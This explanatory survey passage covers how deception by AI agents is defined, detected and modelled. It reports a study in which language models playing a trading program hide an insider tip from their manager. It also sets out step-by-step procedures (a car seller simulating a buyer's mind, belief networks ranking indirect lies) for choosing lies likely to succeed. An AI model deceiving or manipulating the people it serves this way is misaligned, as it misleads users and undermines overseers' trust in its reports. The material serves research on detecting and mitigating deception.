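A definition based on behaviour can be turned into a program. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) took the definition from a longer paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, and wrote a check that runs through every possible setting of a game and returns "deceptive" if all the definition's clauses hold in any one of them. They used the check as a shield during training, so the agent could adopt a higher-reward policy only if that policy passed. For comparison, they trained another agent with the arrow from its decision to the target's decision removed, so that it could not learn to influence the target.

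In the war game, an agent trained without either safeguard learned to bluff, and both safeguards produced the honest policy. Their results differed in the second game, where the target bets on a number from 0 to 2 that only the signaller can see. The signaller normally gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the target bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). The shielded agent learned to always report the number truthfully, but the agent with the missing arrow learned nothing, because it could only earn a reward by influencing the target.

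These are toy problems with a single move each and a target whose policy never changes. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that checking every setting may become intractable in larger games. The check also needs the full causal diagram, which nobody has for a real negotiation.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the intention test and tries it on existing systems. Under the refined test, an agent intends the smallest set of outcomes that, once guaranteed, would make another policy just as good, which excludes side effects. If a man burns down his garage for the insurance and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car, he intends the payout, because he would not light the fire if the money were coming anyway. The car's destruction is a side effect, because guaranteeing it would not stop him from lighting the fire.

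They applied this to CoinRun, a video game where the goal is to collect a coin. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right kept running right even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the agent's behavior, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, gave similar results. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change in its answer shows that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

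GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, which is hard to accept. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was about, in which case it had not intended to teach the user. Alternatively, they suggest, the sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case the model may have had that intention. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, so more observations of this type would not show which is correct.

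They prove that the behavioural test matches an agent's real reasons if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and switches policies only for a strict gain. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting these conditions for the result to apply approximately. The C-4 case is a reason to doubt that, since one added sentence seems to have changed either how the model interpreted the situation or what it was trying to do.

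### Measuring the effect on the target

Some researchers leave the deceiver's reasons out and measure what happens to the target. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception by the listener's regret, which is how much worse off the listener is for having listened:

$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward from acting on prior beliefs}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{reward from acting after the message}]$$

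Positive regret means the speaker was deceptive, and negative regret means it was altruistic. The reward can be the listener's payoff, the accuracy of its beliefs, or a mixture of the two. This definition covers true but misleading statements without special clauses, and it measures the degree of deception instead of giving a yes or no.

In a user study, 50 people rated how deceptive speakers were in conversations involving a house sale, nutrition advice and small talk between colleagues. A mixture of payoff and belief regret correlated with their ratings at 0.70 for the house sale, 0.37 for nutrition and 0.48 for small talk. GPT-4's ratings correlated with theirs at no more than 0.19. Abdulhai and colleagues fitted the mixture by regression, which probably exaggerates its advantage over GPT-4.

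In the war game, the bluff is deception under the causal definition, but the target's regret is zero. Without any signal, the target would rely on the 90% chance of strength and not attack, and it does the same after the bluff. The results differ because regret is measured against silence, while the causal definition uses an honest policy as the baseline, under which the target would have learned the truth. For a buyer, honesty seems the better baseline, since a seller that maintains a false belief does as much damage as one that creates it.

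*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) uses a different baseline, the decision of a victim that reasons deeply enough to see through the bluff. This baseline doesn't help in the war game either, because a target that understands the bluff still cannot tell weak signallers from strong ones, so it still does not attack.

Regret also does not depend on why a message was false. If a buyer loses $2,000 on a crashed car that they bought only because the seller said "No accidents", the regret is $2,000 whether the seller lied, did not know about the crash, or trusted faulty records.

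A measure based only on beliefs also scores a sincerely mistaken speaker as badly as a liar. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a measure, "belief misalignment", which is how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation than before it, divided by the number of statements the speaker made. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs. Across 60 dialogues, belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with human ratings of deception. The next best measure, which counts any change of belief, whether towards the truth or away from it, reached 0.738, and counting false statements reached 0.609. People's sense of how deceptive a conversation was seems to follow the damage to the listener's beliefs quite closely.

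In the survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) define deception by its effects on both sender and receiver. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's response actually or potentially benefits the sender, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's. They leave out intention because nobody can verify it in a machine. But the third condition still requires establishing what the sender believes. The definition would also count as deceptive the weak signaller that simply likes defending. To exclude ordinary errors, they add that the false signal should recur in similar situations, become more likely when it benefits the sender more, and demonstrably change what the receiver does.

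Research on planning uses a looser standard. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) calls a policy deceptive if it leads an observer to the wrong conclusion about the agent's goal. It also counts "equivocal" policies, which make the real goal and a decoy look equally likely. An undecided observer has no false belief, so an equivocal policy is concealment in the terms of the used-car seller example.

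### How much behaviour can settle

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions. Their definition of belief is really a definition of acceptance, which means acting as if something were certain. The target in the war game may think there is a one in ten chance that the signaller is weak and still "believe" that the signaller is strong. They argue that acceptance is what matters when agents want to influence each other's behaviour. That is reasonable for the war game, where only the attack counts. They also concede that a yes-or-no belief may measure deception less precisely than a continuous scale. By their test, a buyer whose doubts rise from 5% to 40% but who buys anyway has not changed its belief.

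The definition also excludes beliefs that make no difference to a decision. If a buyer would buy the car even with a crash on record, then under this definition the buyer has no belief about the crash, and no lie about it can deceive them.

Belief is also harder to test in language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that changing the context easily changes what a model believes, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The test for belief requires telling the agent something and watching what it does, so it may create the belief it was supposed to measure. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) therefore verifies what a customer-service agent knows before calling its false claim a lie.

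*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) splits deception into an intention and a behaviour, and measures both by asking a model whether one item in a network can reach another. It counts errors that fall mostly in one direction as evidence of intention. If the model gives a conflicting answer to a simpler follow-up question, the paper counts that as evidence that the model did not believe its first answer. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) objects that the errors could come from ordinary limits of ability, and that the follow-up shows only which answer the model tends to give after reading a new question.

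Even a plainly false answer may not reflect what the model preferred, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. Shkolnikov therefore measured the probabilities of the possible answers before any were picked, in two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading program that had acted on an insider tip and then had to report to its manager. When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. This is good evidence that misleading the manager was part of the reason for the answer, which is close to what the causal definition requires. However, the effect depended heavily on wording. With positively framed questions it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, and with negatively framed ones it was only 8 and 1.

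Shkolnikov also argues that such results do not show where a deceptive goal came from. Explicitly telling the models to describe the trade as the result of public analysis raised their preference for concealment by 48 and 24 points, compared with giving them only a motive to conceal. Their behaviour without that instruction could still come from patterns in their training data. The causal definition applies wherever the goal came from, because it concerns only whether the agent acted in order to bring about the target's decision. A seller program that lies because its owner told it to maximise profit can still meet all three clauses.

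## Predicting a deceiver by simulating its reasoning

A buyer that knew exactly how a seller program chooses its answers could run the same procedure to predict when the seller would lie. Researchers who build agents from explicit beliefs and rules have written down such procedures, mostly from the deceiver's point of view.

### Block-builders that deceived to get help

An early example is GOLEM, which Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis (1998) presented in *Deceiving in GOLEM*. Its agents share a set of blocks, and each has the goal of building a different structure from them. An agent can move the blocks itself or ask another agent for help, so it might get another agent to do the work by pretending that it cannot move a block.

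GOLEM's agents see different parts of their world, so one can lie about blocks that another cannot see. They can also mislead each other about their abilities, goals and personalities. They deceive only when their goals conflict. Falcone and Firozabadi (1999), in *The challenge of trust*, add that the agents can bluff through their behaviour or leave another agent ignorant of something important. Falcone and Firozabadi also list "accidental deception", which is really unintended misleading by agents that did not foresee all the effects of their actions.

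GOLEM's agents could not lie about the requests they had made or planned to make. Such lies would have required second-order reasoning, which GOLEM lacked, according to *The Great Deceivers* (Dias, Aylett and colleagues, 2013). Suppose one agent asks a second for help and wants to tell a third that it has asked nobody. To plan that lie, the first agent has to consider what the third thinks the other two want and believe.

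### How the seller chooses an answer

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) gives a full procedure for both sides of a conversation. In its worked example, the deceiver, Donald, is trying to sell a BMW to the target, Ivan. Donald believes that the car is unsafe and not worth buying, but wants Ivan to conclude that he should buy it. Ivan doesn't know whether the car is safe, and asks.

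The seller stores a model of the buyer, in which the buyer does not know whether this car is safe and will decide to buy any car it believes is safe. The seller uses this model to try out each possible answer before sending one. The design combines two psychological accounts of how people understand each other. In "theory-theory", people apply stored knowledge about other minds, and in "simulation theory", they imagine being in the other person's place.

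The procedure consists of three algorithms. The first, Simulate ToM (for "theory of mind"), tests a single answer:

1. Add the answer to the stored model of the buyer, as if the buyer had heard it and believed it.
2. Check whether the conclusion that the seller wants now follows.
3. Return "true" if it does and "false" if it does not.

The seller's second algorithm is called Pars Pro Toto, "the part for the whole", because the seller picks a small piece of information from which the buyer will infer the rest:

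1. Run Simulate ToM on every possible answer.
2. For an answer that produces the desired conclusion, estimate the chance that the deception will succeed.
3. Select the answer if the estimate reaches the seller's threshold.
4. If no answer qualifies, pick at random one that does not produce the desired conclusion.

The buyer runs the third algorithm, Totum Ex Parte, "the whole from the part":

1. If it does not know whether the car is safe and thinks that the seller does, ask.
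2. If its trust in the seller is high enough, believe the answer. Otherwise, believe the opposite.
3. If it now believes that the car is safe, check whether this new belief leads it to conclude that it should buy.

When the car is unsafe, the seller's simulation reaches the desired conclusion if the seller says "safe", but not if it says "not safe". The seller therefore either lies or falls back on the truth. The fallback is honest only because the car in the example is unsafe. If the car were safe and the seller's estimate were too low, step 4 would make the seller say "not safe", a lie that would also lose the sale. In the version that Sarkadi and colleagues programmed, the seller instead reports what it believes or admits that it does not know.

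The model doesn't cover a buyer that already has a view on whether to buy the car. In that case, the seller would have to predict how the buyer chooses between its old belief and the new one, which Sarkadi and colleagues leave out because it is complex.

### Trust, skill and confidence

The seller's estimate of success depends on three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, α, is the buyer's trust in what the seller tells it. The second, β, is the seller's communicative skill, which here means its ability to read that trust. The third, γ, is the seller's confidence in its stored model of the buyer. The estimate, θ, is their product:

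$$P(\theta) = P(\alpha) \times P(\beta) \times P(\gamma)$$

Trust and communicative skill come from Interpersonal Deception Theory, an account of how people deceive each other in conversation. Sarkadi and colleagues do not say how an agent should obtain any of the numbers.

Each agent also has a profile that sets its threshold. A reckless seller attempts deception if its estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious seller only if it is at least 0.75. A credulous buyer believes an answer if its trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical buyer only if its trust is at least 0.75.

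Because the formula multiplies by skill, which is at most 1, poor skill can only lower the seller's estimate of the buyer's trust. This makes an unskilled seller more honest than a skilled one, although a seller that reads people badly should sometimes overestimate the buyer's trust. The product is also a poor estimate of the chance of success, because the buyer's response involves no chance. A sceptical buyer always believes the seller at a trust of 0.8 and never does at 0.7.

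The estimate cannot exceed the buyer's trust, so very few lies fail. A cautious seller lies only when the buyer's trust is at least 0.75, which is enough to convince even a sceptical buyer. A reckless seller lies only when trust is at least 0.25, which is enough to convince a credulous buyer. Lies fail only when a reckless seller tells them to a sceptical buyer whose trust is below 0.75.

### An honest answer that misleads the buyer

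Sarkadi and colleagues work through a run in which a cautious seller meets a sceptical buyer. They use letters to stand for the sentences, but the steps are the same for the car. The buyer's trust is 0.4, and the seller's skill and confidence are both 0.8.

1. The buyer asks whether the car is safe.
2. The seller simulates the answer "not safe" and finds that the buyer would not decide to buy.
3. It simulates "safe" and finds that the buyer would.
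4. It estimates its chance of success with this lie as 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256, or about 0.26.
5. This is below 0.75, so the cautious seller gives up on the lie and truthfully answers "not safe".
6. The buyer's trust of 0.4 is also below 0.75, so it believes the opposite, that the car is safe.
7. It concludes that it should buy the car.

The seller told the truth and still got what it wanted. A reckless seller with the same numbers would have done worse. Its estimate of 0.256 is just above the threshold of 0.25, so it would have said "safe", and the buyer would have concluded that the car was unsafe.

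| The seller's answer about an unsafe car | The buyer trusts the seller | The buyer distrusts the seller |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" (a lie) | Believes "safe" and decides to buy | Believes "not safe" |
| "Not safe" (the truth) | Believes "not safe" | Believes "safe" and decides to buy |

Sarkadi and colleagues call the outcome in the bottom right "unintended deception" and consider it their most significant result. They conclude that sceptical agents tend to deceive themselves and can give a would-be deceiver its reward without effort on its part. Credulous buyers make the same mistake when their trust is below 0.25, so the cause is distrust in general, and sceptics distrust over a wider range.

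The name is misleading, because Sarkadi and colleagues' own definition of deception requires an intention to create the false belief. The seller wanted the buyer to think the car was safe, but it had given up on convincing the buyer and expected its answer to have the opposite effect. In his chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), Sarkadi argues that models should represent such cases because they matter for accountability. An investigator who knew only that the seller could deceive and had a motive, and that the buyer was misled, would probably blame the seller for the sale.

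A seller could also produce this outcome on purpose, like the one that sold the crashed red car by telling the truth about it. The seller in the model can't plan this, because its simulation always assumes the buyer believes what it hears. The seller accounts for distrust only afterwards, as a lower chance of success. Sarkadi and colleagues say that planning it would need a higher order of theory of mind. That is true if the seller has to work out why the buyer reverses its answers, but for this one trick it would only need a stored rule that this buyer reverses them.

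### Should distrust mean believing the opposite?

The unintended deception happens only because a distrustful buyer believes the opposite of what it hears. Suppose the buyer's trust is the probability that the seller's answer is true. With a trust of 0.7, a sceptical buyer still reverses the answer, so it has a 70% chance of being wrong. A credulous buyer with a trust between 0.25 and 0.5 makes the opposite mistake of accepting answers that are probably false.

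In the published run, reversing the answer gives the more likely conclusion, since a trust of 0.4 leaves a 60% chance that the car is safe. But the buyer stores "safe" as a belief with no probability attached and acts on it, and few people would buy a car with a 40% chance of being dangerous. An agent that stored the probability, as agents built on belief networks do, could account for that risk.

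The buyer also ignores what the seller wants. A seller that hopes to make a sale has little reason to call a safe car unsafe, so even a distrustful buyer should take "not safe" seriously. But the buyer's model of the seller contains only the belief that the seller knows the answer, so the buyer treats an admission that the car is unsafe the same way as a sales pitch.

Reversal is harder still when there are more than two possible answers. If a distrusted seller says that a car has done 40,000 miles, a buyer who reverses the claim can conclude only that it has done some other distance.

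The buyer could instead ignore an answer from a source it distrusts. In this run, it would then have remained ignorant about the car's safety and would not have decided to buy. Van Ditmarsch's sceptical hearer is also more careful than this buyer, because it rejects a message only when it already believes the opposite. Sarkadi and colleagues give the buyer the goal of no longer being ignorant, which it achieves whether it accepts the answer or believes the opposite. Their result is a good warning against treating distrusted sources as reliable liars, but it doesn't show that scepticism in general is harmful.

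It can make sense for a receiver to reverse messages if it has learned what they mean. In *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, buyers signal their preferences to sellers through their actions, and both sides learn by trial and error. The buyers learn to distort these signals, and suspicious sellers learn to reinterpret them. Those sellers base their new reading on what they have learned, whereas the sceptical buyer in the 2019 model follows a fixed rule and reverses every answer it distrusts.

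Falcone and Firozabadi report an apparently conflicting view from Firozabadi and Jones, that deception can succeed only if the victim trusts the deceiver. But their formal definition uses "trust" in a narrower sense. It requires that the deceiver does not believe p, makes the victim aware of some act, and believes the victim will take this act as sufficient evidence for p. The act can be any message, including "not p". A seller that exploits a buyer's habit of reversing answers meets this definition, because it expects the buyer to treat "not safe" as evidence that the car is safe. The cautious seller in the run does not meet it, because it expects the buyer to believe its words.

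### Beliefs with sources in Jason

Sarkadi and colleagues programmed their model in Jason, a language for agents that have beliefs, desires and intentions. The earlier *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2018) describes a car-dealer agent, also built in Jason, that could lie, bullshit and deceive. That dealer was completely certain about the buyer's mind and did not simulate the effects of its answers.

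Jason automatically labels each belief with its source. If a buyer accepts a seller's claim that a car is safe, the buyer stores `safe(car1)[source(seller)]`. An agent can also store beliefs about others' beliefs, such as `believes(buyer, safe(car1))`. To store the rule that this buyer buys safe cars, the seller uses another type of entry, which records that the buyer would infer one sentence from another.

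The stored model distinguishes two kinds of missing information. If the seller doesn't know whether the buyer has an opinion on the car's safety, its model has no entry on the subject. If the seller knows that the buyer has no opinion, the model records that the buyer believes neither "safe" nor "not safe". The seller attempts deception only in the second case, because in the first the buyer might already have read the inspection report.

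One of the program's rules brings back the sincerity assumption. It says that an agent believes a sentence if it is the source of that sentence:

`believes(Ag, Prop) :- Prop[source(Ag)]`

(The symbol `:-` means "if".) A buyer that accepts the lie about the BMW therefore also concludes that the seller believes the car is safe, as a liar would want.

When a buyer distrusts an answer, the program stores the opposite sentence but still labels the seller as its source. In the run above, the seller says "not safe" and the buyer stores `safe(bmw)[source(seller)]`. The buyer then applies the rule and infers that the seller believes the car is safe, which is consistent with the suspicion that the seller lied. But the stored sentence is not what the seller said, so if the brakes fail a week later, the buyer's records will wrongly list the seller as the source of the claim that the car was safe. A buyer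 that wants to judge sellers on their history should store each message separately from whatever it decides to believe.

Sarkadi and colleagues also use the program's rules to work through a successful lie. The seller is reckless, the buyer is sceptical, and trust, skill and confidence are all 0.8. The estimate of success is 0.51, which is enough for a reckless seller, so the seller says the BMW is safe. The buyer's trust is above 0.75, so it believes this and decides to buy. A cautious seller would have told the truth, and the buyer would have walked away.

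### What the buyer could predict

A buyer that knew these rules could do better than accept or reverse each answer. Suppose its trust is 0.4 and it knows the seller is cautious. The seller's estimate of success cannot exceed 0.4, so the seller will not lie. The buyer can therefore believe "not safe" and avoid the mistake in the published run. If its trust is below 0.25, it can rely on the answer even if the seller is reckless.

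This reasoning fails if the seller anticipates it, because a seller that knows the buyer will now believe its answers should judge a lie more likely to succeed, and so lie. To predict that, the buyer needs a model of how the seller models the buyer. The target as published has no such model, and Sarkadi and colleagues propose, as future work, that the target use simulation to detect deception.

### The cost of nested models

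Dias and colleagues designed an agent that can represent beliefs about beliefs to any depth. Each agent keeps a model of every other agent, and each model has its own beliefs, inference rules and models of the other agents.

With three agents, A needs one model of B and one of C at the first level. At the second level, A's model of B contains models of A and C, and its model of C contains models of A and B. That makes six models. A third level brings the total to 14, and a fourth to 30. In general, for n agents and k levels, each agent needs

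$$(n-1) + (n-1)^2 + \dots + (n-1)^k$$

models. Five agents with two levels need 20 models each, and a third level raises this to 84. Each model takes time to update, so Dias and colleagues stop at two levels. They note that people also find deeper reasoning a strain.

The agent has to decide which models to update after each event. Suppose agent A sees an event and knows that B and C saw it too, but that B could not see C. A adds the event to its models of B and C. It doesn't add the event to its model of B's model of C, because B has no reason to think that C saw it. Special rules cover cases such as a whisper, which only one listener hears even when other agents are in the room.

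Once the models are up to date, the agent can plan to change an entry in any of them. For example, it can try to bring about "John suspects Rob" or, one level deeper, "John thinks that I suspect Rob". For simplicity, the agent assumes that everyone else uses the same inference rules as it does, so it will misjudge an opponent that reasons differently. Its models of others also leave out planning, so it can predict what they will conclude but not what they are planning to do.

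### The Werewolf experiment

Dias and colleagues tested whether a second level helps a liar in a simplified version of Werewolf, a party game. They were developing the game to teach children aged 9 to 11 about cultural differences in rules. One of five players is secretly the werewolf, and the other four are potential victims. In each round, every player accuses someone, and the group then expels one player, who reveals their identity. The werewolf wins if it survives until only one victim is left.

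The victims reason with fixed rules. They become suspicious of anyone who accused a player who turned out to be innocent in the previous round. They stop suspecting a player who accuses someone they also suspect.

Dias and colleagues built two versions of the werewolf. The one-level version tries to get rid of victims who suspect it, and to make victims suspect players nobody has accused yet. The two-level version tries to avoid attention. It tries to make victims believe it shares their suspicions, so it accuses players who are already under suspicion. The victims have one-level theory of mind in both conditions.

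Each version played ten games. The one-level werewolf never reached the fourth and last round, so it lost every game. The two-level werewolf won two games and lasted 0.6 rounds longer on average. This is weak evidence that the second level helps, because if the two versions were equally good, both wins would still go to the two-level version about 24% of the time.

The versions also differ in their tactics, which makes the result harder to interpret. Dias, Reis and Paiva (2013) explain in *Lie to Me* that both werewolves know the victims' inference rules and can work out whom each victim suspects. One of those rules clears anyone who accuses a victim's own suspect. A one-level werewolf could therefore discover that joining an existing accusation makes it look innocent, without considering what the victim thinks the werewolf believes. The experiment would isolate the second level better if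 both versions could choose from the same tactics.

Dias and colleagues also asked 60 people to watch a recorded game and rate the players. Each person saw one version. Viewers rated the two-level werewolf as much more intelligent and much better at deceiving the others. But everyone who saw a given version watched the same video, which showed that version's best-scoring game. The ratings therefore show only that people found one game more convincing than the other, not how either version usually comes across.

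*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) gives a clearer example of what a second level adds. In its game, players hide which team they belong to. If a red player can see a general and thinks the blue player knows this, some moves would give the red player away. If it thinks the blue player doesn't know about the general, it may be able to make them safely. The red player therefore has to consider what the blue player believes the red player can see. The paper's agents also stop at second-order theory of mind, because earlier work found that further levels bring little benefit. In the simulated societies of *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, however, deception drives the emergence of higher levels.

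## Modelling deception with belief networks

A belief network is a set of nodes joined by arrows, in which each node is an uncertain proposition with a probability. When an agent learns something about one node, the probabilities of connected nodes can change too. The sceptical buyer of the BMW could have used a belief network to store its doubts about the car instead of simply believing it was safe.

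### How a belief network works

Suppose we want to know whether it rained last night. Rain and a garden sprinkler both wet the ground, so the network has arrows from "rain" and "sprinkler" to "wet ground". No arrows lead into the two causes, so each needs only a base rate, its probability before we see any evidence. We'll use 0.3 for rain and 0.2 for the sprinkler. "Wet ground" depends on both causes, so it needs a conditional probability table with a column for each combination of their values.

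| | No rain, sprinkler off | No rain, sprinkler on | Rain, sprinkler off | Rain, sprinkler on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground wet | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Ground dry | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the numbers gives the probability of any complete situation. For example, the chance that it rained, the sprinkler stayed off and the ground got wet is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.216.

To reason backwards from the wet ground to its cause, we use Bayes' rule, in which the vertical bar means "given":

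$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet}) = \frac{P(\text{wet} \mid \text{rain})\,P(\text{rain})}{P(\text{wet})}$$

The probabilities of all the situations with wet ground add up to 0.429, and those that also have rain contribute 0.275 of that total. Seeing wet ground therefore raises the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.275/0.429, or about 0.64.

If a neighbour then mentions that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain drops to 0.32, almost back to its base rate. This drop is called explaining away, and it happens when another cause of the same effect becomes more likely. The sprinkler does not affect the weather, but once we know it was on, we no longer need rain to explain the wet ground.

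A message can also be a node. When a seller says "No accidents", the arrows into that node could come from the car's history and the seller's honesty, and the buyer can reason backwards from the message to both.

### Lying about a connected belief

In *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?*, De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues (2003) used belief networks to plan deception. In their simulator, Mouth of Truth, a sender tries to change what a receiver believes. They applied it to a simplified version of Turing's Imitation Game, in which an interrogator questions hidden players to work out who they are.

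The sender doesn't have to lie about the belief it wants to change. In an example from Dias and colleagues, a sender that wants the receiver to doubt that it rained says that the floor outside is dry. In the network above, a receiver that believed this without having looked outside would lower its probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.04.

An indirect lie can be useful when the receiver would be suspicious of a direct one. If the sender obviously benefits from people thinking that it stayed dry, the receiver will doubt "It did not rain" but may accept "The floor is dry". However, the indirect lie has to fit what the receiver has observed, and a receiver that has seen the wet ground will reject it. The sender could then say that the sprinkler was on, which would explain away the wet ground and lower the probability of rain from 0.64 to 0.32.

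The remark about the sprinkler might even be true. It would then be a half-truth, but a weaker kind than Sakama and colleagues define, in which the speaker expects the hearer to draw a false conclusion. Here the sender only makes the receiver less sure that it rained, which may be all the sender needs. Unless the receiver comes to believe that it stayed dry, the sender has not strictly deceived anyone about the rain.

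A sender choosing between messages has to consider how much each would change the receiver's mind and whether the receiver would believe it. De Rosis and colleagues model the change in the receiver's mind as the impact of the information. They also discuss several criteria a receiver might use to decide whether to believe a message, including how plausible the content is, how informative the source is and how safe the information is.

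The message with the largest impact may not be the best one. Suppose the receiver has seen the wet ground, and the sender guesses that the receiver has a 20% chance of believing a direct denial of rain and an 80% chance of believing the remark about the sprinkler. The simplest way to combine impact and credibility is to multiply them.

| Message | Probability of rain if believed | Fall from 0.64 | Chance of being believed | Expected fall |
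|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It did not rain" | 0 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| "The sprinkler was on" | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.26 |

The remark about the sprinkler has half the impact of denying that it rained, but twice the expected effect. This ranking depends heavily on the guesses, which are invented. If the receiver were equally likely to believe either message, the sender should deny that it rained. An evaluation study by De Rosis and colleagues supported their method but led them to revise part of it.

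A deceiver can target the causal links in a receiver's belief network as well as its beliefs. *Causal Persuasion*, a 2026 analysis of arguments about cause and effect, describes how a sender can persuade a naive receiver who already holds one mistaken causal link to accept a different false one. The sender first debunks the existing mistake, which need not be directly related to the new false link, and then offers a replacement model that includes that link. The receiver accepts both the correction and the new model. For example, a car seller might correct a buyer's wrong idea about how colour affects resale prices while also suggesting that a recent inspection rules out an old crash.

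### Guessing how the receiver reasons

All of these calculations use the receiver's network, which the sender cannot see. Mouth of Truth therefore treats the receiver as having the sender's beliefs and reasoning rules, much as the werewolf of Dias and colleagues assumes that everyone shares its inference rules. This fails when the receiver knows something the sender does not. If the receiver knows that the sprinkler can't reach the patch of ground it saw, the remark about the sprinkler won't change its belief about rain, and it may wonder why the sender brought it up.

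Nielsen and Parsons's *An Application of Formal Argumentation* provides a framework in which agents, each with its own Bayesian network, argue about a possible consensus network. This suits cooperative agents, but a deceiver benefits from the differences between the networks and has little reason to resolve them.

Carofiglio and de Rosis, two of Mouth of Truth's creators, describe a persuasion system in *Combining Logical with Emotional Reasoning in Natural Argumentation* that keeps a separate network for the receiver and revises it during the conversation. They call this a second-order belief network because it contains the system's beliefs about the receiver's beliefs. The system tests each candidate argument on this network before using one. It first looks for arguments that rest on facts the receiver probably accepts, then estimates the hope or fear each would arouse. The change in an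 emotion depends on the change in the probability of reaching a goal, multiplied by how much the receiver values that goal.

In their example, the system tries to persuade someone to eat more vegetables. Because this person exercises and does not smoke, the system infers that they care about their health and argues that vegetables prevent illness. The person replies that they like salami, do not care about being healthy, and exercise for aesthetic reasons. The system then switches to arguing that vegetables improve one's appearance. This is explaining away again, since vanity now accounts for the exercise, making it weaker evidence that the person cares about health. The advice is honest, but a deceiver could use the same method to find out which lie would work.

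Even a sender that knows everything the receiver believes can go wrong by assuming that it applies Bayes' rule correctly. Grether's α-β model describes people who don't. It works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{prior odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. A β below 1 means the receiver reacts too little to evidence, and an α below 1 means it gives too little weight to base rates.

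*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains language models to imitate such receivers. In one example, the receiver has a β of 0.304 and starts from even odds that a defendant is guilty. If this receiver heard evidence that was nine times as likely from a guilty defendant as from an innocent one, it would raise its probability of guilt to only 0.66, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.90. A sender that assumed the receiver reasoned perfectly would therefore overestimate the effect of its message. In this example, the trained model imitated the receiver more closely in the first round than it did before training.

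A learned agent's reward can also depend directly on how an observer updates its beliefs. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, players earn a bonus of −log ρ for each action, where ρ estimates the factor by which the action would multiply a Bayesian observer's odds that the player has its true role. If a red player makes a move that is half as likely from red players as from blue ones, ρ is 0.5 and the bonus is about 0.69. A move that raises the observer's odds on the true role has a ρ above 1, which makes the bonus negative and reduces the player's reward.

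A target that applies Bayes' rule perfectly is still vulnerable if its network leaves out the possibility of deception. *Deception through Half-Truths* (2019) models an observer that predicts the future from what it can see, for example what a politician will do in office from their promises, personality and voting record. The observer updates correctly on these facts, but without a node for the deceiver, it can't account for the possibility that someone chose which facts it sees.

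### Two inspectors who might be lying

Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019), in *Deception in evidential reasoning*, built a network with such a node. In their example, police are holding a suspect who may be a mob's hitman. Two inspectors, Graham and McGarret, each report whether he is. They are normally reliable, but some logs suggest that both may be working for the mob.

The probability that the suspect is guilty is 0.1, and so is the probability that the inspectors are colluding with the mob. Honest inspectors give the right answer 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Colluding inspectors know the truth and always lie, either to protect the hitman or to frame an innocent man. Arrows lead from both "guilt" and "collusion" to each inspector's report, and each report has the same probability table.

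| The inspector's report | Honest, suspect innocent | Honest, suspect guilty | Colluding, suspect innocent | Colluding, suspect guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| "Innocent" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

The first column contains the honest errors about innocent suspects, the 0.05 in the second column is the honest error about guilty suspects, and the last two columns contain the lies. The more a colluder and an honest inspector differ in how often they would accuse an innocent man, the more we can learn about collusion from an accusation.

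Suppose that both inspectors say "guilty". Four situations are possible.

| Situation | Probability beforehand | Chance of two "guilty" reports | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, suspect guilty | 0.09 | 0.9025 | 0.0812 |
| Honest, suspect innocent | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| Colluding, suspect guilty | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Colluding, suspect innocent | 0.09 | 1 | 0.0900 |

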